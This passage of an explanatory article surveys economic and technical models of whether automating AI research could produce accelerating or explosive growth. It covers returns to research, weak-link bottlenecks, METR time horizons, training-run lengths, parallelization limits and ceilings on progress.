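Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Self-improvement needs only the narrow kind. AI could keep getting better at optimizing algorithms, and probably at much of mathematics and coding, while improving slowly at other work. Recalcitrance would then be low for some abilities and high for others in the same system. The two kinds of capability may not be so separate, since progress on tasks that are easy to check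 could eventually improve performance on other tasks.

There is also an argument that data will not be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work that found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data. If this continues, automated researchers could find ways for models to learn more from a fixed supply of text. But this would not help much with skills that the text hardly covers.

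### When the stock of chips can grow

The discussion so far has been based on a fixed stock of chips, which makes it easier to see what software can do alone. But the world's total AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022. AI already helps engineers design chips, and it could later help automate the factories that make them.

In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, more chips would not necessarily let a company run more full-size experiments. If it doubled the compute for both its research and its frontier training run, it could run only as many as before. But the larger training run would produce a more capable model even if nobody improved the algorithms, so progress would no longer depend on software research alone.

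*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI can improve software, hardware and the wider economy together. It describes two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, research in one field makes research in another more productive, as when better chips help people find better algorithms. In the economic kind, AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips, and the chips run more AI workers.

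A factory owner can reinvest profits in more machines, but each new machine adds less when there are no more workers to operate it, so this loop doesn't produce runaway growth with ordinary machines. If AI can do some of the workers' tasks, the owner can also buy more labor.

Several weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up that technology's own progress by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Growth in either technology would slow by itself, because 0.7 is below 1. But when both are 1% better, each improves 1.1% faster, so growth accelerates.

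The general condition works the same way, using a square table, or matrix, of the strength of every link between the technologies and stocks. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, is above 1. In the example it is 1.1. Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" to mean super-exponential growth, which in their model reaches infinity at a finite date.

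Applying the condition to the economy requires only three kinds of information: labor's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarizes the main results for general readers.

| What AI automates | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| 8% of tasks in every sector | The economy's long-run growth rate doubles |
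| 13% of tasks in every sector | Growth becomes explosive |
| All software research, and 5% of tasks in other sectors | Output reaches infinity within six years |

The effect of automation on growth rises steeply near the threshold. The first eight percentage points of automation only double the growth rate, but the next five make growth explosive.

Automating hardware research does the most to bring about explosive growth. Automating a task there moves the economy about ten times as far toward it as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services, because returns to chip research have historically diminished much less than returns to research in other sectors. The r for chip research is about 5, compared with roughly 0.3 for the American economy. A model that includes only software therefore leaves out the technology in which extra research effort has had the highest returns.

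Thirteen percent is surprisingly low, but if AI has automated only slightly more than that share of tasks, output might still take many decades to reach infinity. The six-year scenario is faster mainly because AI does all software research from the start.

The economic loop also seems weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The loop is clearer at AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year and helps pay for more chips. But most of their spending still comes from outside investors, so the growth in chips depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn.

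The low threshold also depends on how the model combines the work of people and AI. Davidson and colleagues use the borderline case, σ = 1, in which enough AI labor can always raise output further, however slowly the remaining human tasks improve. If the tasks are complements, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

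## Can research speed up while some tasks still need people?

How quickly AI has to take over new tasks depends on how much the remaining human work slows research down. If AI does nine-tenths of a research project instantly but people take as long as before on the remaining tenth, the project goes at most ten times as fast, like the computer program in Thorstad's example. If people keep only a hundredth of the work, it goes at most 100 times as fast.

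The tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go, even if everyone moves to those tasks. Suppose a company spreads 1,000 researchers evenly over ten tasks and AI takes over nine of the tasks. All 1,000 researchers can then work on the tenth, which gets ten times as much labor. If every task is essential, research goes at most ten times as fast.

### The weakest link

The argument comes from growth economics. In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of industries that are hard to improve, including many services, grows. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this observation to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth, and compared the economy to a chain with weak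 links.

In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, but its growth rate becomes steady instead of rising. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, even as their share of the tasks shrinks toward zero. They conclude that the tasks that still need people could also prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

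Charles Jones, who also devised the research equation, notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. He thinks AI could well speed up economic growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

AI research could differ from these examples. Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given, but in AI research it depends on how good AI is. Faster research could therefore shrink the human share of the work sooner, which would speed up research again.

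### Why AI needs both capability and efficiency

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, models this feedback in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The usual research equation adds up all research labor into one total. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and separates two kinds of progress:

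- **Capability** (α) is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as efficiency, not capability.

Multiplying efficiency by inference compute gives the supply of AI labor, measured in human researchers.

How much this labor helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. For example, a company might partly make up for less careful planning by running more tests. If σ is 0.5 and X is the AI labor as a multiple of the human workforce, total research effort is:

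1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²)

If there isn't enough AI labor to do all the tasks AI can do, people help with them and the total is 1 + X. The table compares the result with what the human workforce could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 10 times the human workforce | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

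In the top row, only efficiency improves. When AI can do half of the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labor raises research effort only from 3.6 to 4, because people can't keep up with the other half. In the first column, only capability improves. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same AI labor has to cover more tasks.

The ceiling in the middle row is 100 rather than 10 because tasks can partly substitute for one another. In general, the ceiling is 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). With 90% of tasks automated, it is 10 in the strictest version of the argument, where σ is 0, and about 370 if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

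### The two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli assumes that both kinds of progress depend on A, the level of technology in the research equation. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

- Efficiency: λη > β
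- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition requires AI labor to grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. The second requires the share of tasks that need people to shrink fast enough that those tasks don't hold up the rest. The (1 − σ) term makes the second condition easier to meet when tasks can partly replace one another.

Dividing each left-hand side by the right gives a measure of returns:

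r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of times AI labor doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If η is 1, r_E equals r = λ/β. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles for each such doubling. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates, and it has to be above 1.

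The share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero in this model, but research can keep accelerating as long as that share keeps shrinking fast enough. If AI could never do the last 10% of tasks, research effort would eventually level off and the acceleration would end.

### What the data give

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns, r_E, by dividing the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of research staff, using natural logarithms. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, so r_E is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

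Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic sorted its own research work into 378 categories and rated them, but published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more compute.

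The next step is to convert a longer time horizon into a larger share of work. If research work is spread over short and long tasks in the same way as the longer tasks in METR's test set, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. With a σ of 0.61, this gives:

r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rarer, and 1.93 is the yearly increase in the logarithm of the time horizon. Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random 200,000 times, within ranges based on published estimates.

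| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. The central figure for capability is rather optimistic because it uses values of σ and of the spread of task lengths that are both towards the favorable end of their ranges. The median in the simulations was only 2.01, but efficiency returns were still lower than capability returns in 80% of draws.

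Efficiency growth is also the main source of uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Knowing its rate exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The last column shows the efficiency returns under each estimate.

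| What researchers measured | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute for pretraining language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute for training computer vision models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Changes to language models that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

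The first estimate is the most relevant to the model because it concerns running AI rather than training it, but it covers only a few open models over a short period. The last estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' work on ideas that help only at large scale. Without it, the average would give efficiency returns of about 1.26.

### Why 49% is not a probability

The 49% is the share of combinations that met both conditions. It depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and nobody knows how likely each value in those ranges is. The share is close to half because the median of the smaller return is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold, so a modest change to one input could change the share a lot. For example, if research effort includes compute for experiments, the growth of research effort rises from 0.86 to about 1.15 and the central estimate of efficiency returns falls to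 0.8.

The model also leaves out factors that could matter more than any of its inputs. It doesn't include a shortage of compute for experiments, which could prevent acceleration even if both conditions held. It could also underestimate acceleration, because it treats an AI that is much better than any person at choosing research directions as only more efficient at that one task, though such an AI might transform the whole field.

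The data also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while the running-cost figures cover April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli says data this noisy can't support a precise probability, and treats the result as evidence that an explosion is plausible. The finding that efficiency is probably the tighter constraint is more reliable, because it depends only on which of the two returns is smaller.

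### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

The capability estimate assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. This is a simplification, since METR's time horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. The simplification would cause little error if difficulty rose steadily with task length, but that is only partly true.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Growth measured while the best models' time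 horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes is a poor guide to later growth, so Tadepalli's growth rate, which starts in 2023, could be too high.

Errors in the human completion times seem less serious. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The time horizons changed substantially, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Tadepalli uses only the growth rate, so most of these errors matter little. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, though this is untested. If so, a typical person would take longer on those tasks than the data suggest, and the true growth would be faster.

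There is also little data on long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in Tadepalli's sample took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. At the pessimistic end of the range, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, giving capability returns of about 1.4. Returns would also be about 1.4 if σ were 0, meaning that tasks could not replace one another. Either change alone leaves the condition satisfied, but both together would lower returns to about 0.5.

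A bigger worry is that the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for AI in much of research. METR's tasks have a clear scope, and a computer can score them. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three. Deciding which question to study might take an experienced researcher an afternoon, yet be harder for AI than a week of well-defined programming. If so, the time horizon could keep doubling while the share of research that only people can do shrank much more slowly.

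### Growth spurts

Even if AI is speeding up research now, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of model development where people can check an improvement cheaply, such as making a finished model less expensive to run. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, which are expensive to test. Progress could then come in spurts, with AI rapidly improving one component until another limits further progress.

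Suppose building a model takes 100 units of compute, 90 for a process that AI helps to improve and 10 for one that it doesn't. If the first process becomes twice as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. If its efficiency doubles again, the total falls only to 32.5, and no improvement to this process can bring the total below 10.

The acceleration can end long before that limit. Overall progress accelerates only while three terms sum to more than 1: the direct effect of better algorithms, the effect through more capable AI, and a negative term for the shrinking importance of the process that AI is improving. The table uses a direct effect of 0.5 and an AI effect of 0.8 times that process's share of the compute. The negative term is then minus the other process's share.

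| Doublings of the AI-assisted process | Total compute needed | Overall efficiency | AI-assisted share of compute | Sum of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 90% | 1.12 |
| 1 | 55 | 1.8 | 82% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 69% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 4.7 | 53% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 22% | −0.10 |

Overall efficiency could still rise tenfold in this example, but progress stops accelerating before the first doubling is complete. It could accelerate again if AI learned to improve the other process too, and a series of well-timed spurts might look much like steady acceleration. An acceleration in one year is therefore weak evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating over the next few.

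Outsiders would find it hard to tell how close a company was to such a bottleneck. METR looked for signs of one in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and a component that AI has barely begun to improve may not become a noticeable bottleneck until the others are far ahead.

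### Better algorithms without better judgment

Progress could also accelerate only in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, the ones that help to improve algorithms, and not in the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. (Their own rough calibration suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.)

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them fast enough. Suppose the total feedback within algorithm research is 1.2, above the threshold of 1, so algorithms accelerate. If every 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency also makes further gains 0.3% less effective at improving broad capabilities, the total feedback for broad capabilities is 0.9. They then keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate. This could happen if practical skills needed data that better algorithms couldn't replace.

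In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a similar "growing chasm" between tasks where people can easily check success and open-ended tasks. They think most tests of AI research ability cover only the checkable kind. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

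METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers both kinds of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

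These failures matter for self-improvement as well as the economy, because research includes open-ended work. If AI can optimize code but can't choose a promising research direction, people still limit the speed of the narrow loop. Algorithms that are easy to test could then improve quickly, while larger ideas would come only as fast as people could produce them.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) objects that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and is improving rapidly on those too. Finding algorithms that learn from fewer examples is probably a checkable task, so progress on such tasks could lead to broader progress.

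Todd's distinction fits Tadepalli's model, where acceleration depends on how fast the human-only share of tasks shrinks rather than how large it is today. If AI's judgment stayed two years behind its other skills but improved at the same rate, the need for people would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. However, Todd lists research taste, the ability to choose good questions and experiments, among the few skills that may be improving more slowly than average. The rejected papers and useless evaluations show that AI is behind on open-ended research, but one round of tests can't show how fast it is catching up. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models.

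## How short can each round become, and how far can the gains go?

Even if AI took over all of the research, including the open-ended part, each round of improvement would still take time. In the research equation, every gain helps with the next one immediately, but a real company first has to find an improvement, build it into a model and put the model to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the "generation time", a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

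Ignoring the rounds does little harm if they are short. When a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 meters away, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, which we often don't notice. But a round of AI improvement can take months, so ignoring the rounds may do more harm there.

### Why the rounds have to shrink

Suppose a system starts at a level of 1 and improves at a monthly rate equal to the square of its level. This is Bostrom's second scenario without any outside help. If the gains compound continuously, the level becomes infinite after exactly one month. If they arrive only at the end of each month, the level stays finite on every date, reaching 2 after one month, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and over three million after five.

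Ord proves that a process made up of rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without limit.

If the rounds take infinite time in total, only finitely many can end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level on that date is finite. If the rounds take finite time in total, infinitely many end before some date, and if their gains add up without limit, the level will have passed every finite value by then.

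Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total time grows without limit. Even if each round multiplied the system's level, A, by 2^A, A would never reach infinity, though starting from 1 it would have 620 digits after four rounds, or about two months. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, all the rounds together take about 100 months. A system that gained just 1/n of a point in round n would then reach infinity in a little over eight years.

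The next table compares rounds that keep halving in length with rounds that halve until they reach a minimum of one month. The first round takes a year, and each round doubles the system's level.

| Round | Level afterwards | Length if rounds keep halving | Total months | Length with a one-month minimum | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 months | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 18 | 6 months | 18 |
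| 4 | 16 | 1.5 months | 22.5 | 1.5 months | 22.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 11 days | 23.6 | 1 month | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 23.98 | 1 month | 28.5 |
| 20 | About a million | 1 minute | Just under 24 | 1 month | 38.5 |

With the minimum round length, the system's level never becomes infinite, but it reaches a million times its starting value in a little over three years. By then it is growing 4,096-fold a year, compared with the roughly sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency that Chan and colleagues start from. If each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would be faster than exponential even with a fixed minimum. Ord thinks super-exponential growth that never becomes infinite is much more likely than growth that reaches infinity in a finite time.

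The doubling time can fall even if the rounds don't get shorter. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first doubles a system's ability, the second quadruples it and the third multiplies it by eight. The doubling time then falls from three months to one and a half, and then to one.

### How long a round takes today

AI's feedback loops run at very different speeds. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Designing a better way to pretrain models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly, because a better scaffold leaves the model itself unchanged.

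The most important slow step seems to be the training run, which already takes months. Epoch AI found that training time for the most advanced language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth their cost, a limit the trend would reach around 2027. Companies chose longer runs to get more computing out of their chips, so they could choose shorter ones again. Still, the trend toward longer runs is the opposite of what singular growth would require.

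Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress.

### Spending gains on faster training

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. It can therefore use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs.

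Davidson roughly estimates that, with research fully automated, software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company also has to halve the training time, which takes one more doubling. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a more extreme scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, the company now needs two, so retraining makes the most difference to the fastest scenarios.

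His spreadsheet models show a much longer delay. They give the number of months from full automation until AI's abilities reach infinity.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Training runs start at 30 days | Training runs start at 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delay is longer because the spreadsheet starts with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, while the first training run still takes 30 or 100 days. The 20% estimate assumes the company has been shortening its runs as its research sped up. Retraining would therefore delay progress more if automation came suddenly. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or companies can make large gains without retraining.

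Every row in the table ends at infinity because the model assumes training runs can keep getting shorter forever. If runs had a minimum length, no row would end at infinity. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and adding more chips doesn't remove that wait. This is a bigger obstacle to shortening runs than the lost efficiency, since cutting a 100-day run to one day would use up fewer than seven doublings.

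### How many researchers can work at once?

The usual equation for research has the same problem. It assumes that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there are already. Even with a λ of 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast, so a year's progress would take about half a minute.

Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He gives the example of a factory whose owners want to make robots more quickly or cheaply. However many of today's engineers they hired, the engineers could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

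In Trammell's model, research effort depends on either the number of researchers or the ability to divide up their work and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. He calls this ability parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project. Such tools can improve, so the limit on how many researchers are useful at any moment may rise over time.

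The important factor is how quickly the limit rises. Suppose again that each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more work than the last and doubles the number of AI researchers.

| Rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 75% | The limit makes no difference |
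| 75% | 86% | Progress accelerates, but more slowly |
| 50% | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
| 25% | 120% | Progress slows down |

An r above 1 is therefore not enough for acceleration in Trammell's model. But progress on fixed hardware still doesn't accelerate if r is below 1, so the existing estimates of r remain useful.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and they can share code and experimental results. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. At present, though, copies have the same blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers might eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

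Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than difficulty coordinating them. But hardly anyone has studied how quickly this limit rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much it helps to improve their coordination tools.

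### What could stop the gains?

Progress could also stop because there was nothing left to gain. Ord lists several possible ceilings, and some are much lower than others:

- The first system might have a flaw that its successors inherit, so progress stalls early.
- Training data leaves out a lot, including skills that people can't easily put into words. An AI could be very intelligent and still have no way to learn them.
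- The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other kind of algorithm running on the same chips.
- The best possible silicon chip might be far below what physics allows.
- A mind that used the resources of the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used only our solar system, but spreading that far would take a very long time.
- Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was unfair to it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

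An intelligence explosion would produce a perfectly rational machine only if it reached the last of these limits, as people who discuss it sometimes assume it would. If it ended at one of the others, the result could be much less capable, and two explosions that started from different systems might end at different levels.

The research equation has no ceiling, so it can't predict where progress would stop. A's growth rate is a positive number multiplied by a power of A, which never reaches zero, so A eventually passes every level, even when r is below 1.

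To produce a plateau, you have to add something to the equation. The simplest example starts with exponential growth and subtracts a term that begins small:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. When A is 1% of the ceiling, it still grows at 99% of its initial rate. At half the ceiling it grows at half the initial rate, and at the ceiling it stops growing. If AI followed this curve, researchers would have little warning of the ceiling, because the growth rate would barely fall until AI was within a factor of 100 of it.

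### A model with a ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how far away the ceiling is and how quickly AI might approach it. Its model begins when AI can do all AI research and holds the stock of chips fixed. The model has four main inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up: how much faster software improves just after full automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
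| r at that point | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of research for each doubling of parallel labor (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed about this gave estimates implying that software would improve about ten times as fast. When asked about each source of speed separately, they gave answers that implied 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

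The value of p is low because researchers duplicate each other's work and need compute for experiments. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 23% faster. The model uses the borderline case, σ = 1, for the trade-off between labor and compute.

The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI to automate all AI research takes about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, with a range of 100 to a million times. Matching the brain's efficiency would close that gap.

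They then list ways to do better than a brain. For example, people don't live long enough to take in as much data as their brains could use, and experts spend only part of their time learning things that matter to their work. Together these improvements might bring a further gain of 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold, for a total of between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. Since the effective compute used in training has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat this total as 6 to 16 years of progress.

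### One run of the model

The run below uses the median value of each input. The model assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, counting gains in ability as equivalent to extra researchers, and that software and compute each contributed half of recent AI progress. One year of overall progress therefore equals eight doublings of software. The limit is 88 doublings away.

With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The model finds the length of the next one by multiplying by:

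2^(p × (1/r − 1)) = 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) ≈ 0.966

The second doubling is therefore about 3% shorter than the first. The model also lowers r by about 0.014 after each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit.

| Years of progress completed | r | Days for the next doubling | Months since the start | Months taken by the latest year of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 | 0 | |
| 1 | 1.09 | 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
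| 2 | 0.98 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 10 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 14 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 27 | 15.1 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 79 | 26.4 | 11.4 |

About 4.4 years of progress fit into the first year, mostly because of the initial jump in speed. Acceleration after the jump adds very little. At its fastest, progress is only a third faster than it was just after the jump, and r falls below 1 before the second year of progress is complete. By the sixth year of progress, AI is improving at roughly its pace before the jump, though it has covered only about half the distance to the limit.

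### How likely is a large explosion?

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

| Progress at the recent pace | Share of runs that fit it into a year | Share that fit it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to about 60% and 20%. For comparison, the first version of ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's o3 came three years after that. Any growth in the stock of chips would add to this progress.

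The 20% figure is low mainly because two conditions must both hold. The software's limit has to be more than ten years of progress away, which is true in 60% of draws, and r has to start above 1, which is true in 58%. Both are true in about 35% of draws, but r falls as the software approaches its limit, so many of those runs slow down too soon.

Allowing for retraining hardly changes the results. It makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual, the latter because a company can train for longer when progress is slow. Another version of the model starts before full automation and lets the speed-up build over five years. It raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but it also uses more favorable ranges for r and the distance to the limits.

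Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns of "garbage in, garbage out". The model leaves out the possibility that a new paradigm makes progress much faster, and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. The rule for lowering r could also be wrong in either direction, since returns might fall sharply long before the limit or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of it. When returns fall matters a lot, because the exponential curve with a ceiling keeps nearly all its speed until late, while r in the model starts falling immediately.

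One critic objected online that the model was far more detailed than the evidence behind it. Davidson and Houlden guess that a fundamentally better learning algorithm than the brain's might bring a 3- to 30-fold gain, and the critic asked why it could not be 300 or three million. Davidson replied that this estimate covered any improvements missing from the rest of the list, and that he had asked various people for their guesses. He agreed that the real uncertainty was wider than the model's range. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely, and perhaps very small ones too. The 20% figure depends on that range much more than the 60% figure does, because few runs come close to the limit within three years of progress.

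Trammell's argument casts doubt on both figures. In the model, each extra researcher contributes less than the last, but any number can work at once. If companies could not coordinate such a large workforce, even the initial eightfold jump might be an overestimate.

### From a faster exponential to a plateau

Ord combines the limits on time and ability into a sequence of phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, AI's abilities approach their limit and level off.

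The table shows how this could look. It assumes that the first round takes 12 months and that each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Each round doubles AI's level until it nears a ceiling of a million times its starting level.

| Phase | Pattern of growth | Approximate months | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the research | Exponential, doubling every year | Before month 0 | Up to 1 |
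| Rounds get shorter | Super-exponential | 0 to 22 | 1 to 16 |
| Rounds stay at one month | Exponential, doubling every month | 22 to 32 | 16 to 10,000 |
| AI approaches the ceiling | Slowing, then flat | 32 to 45 | 10,000 to 990,000 |

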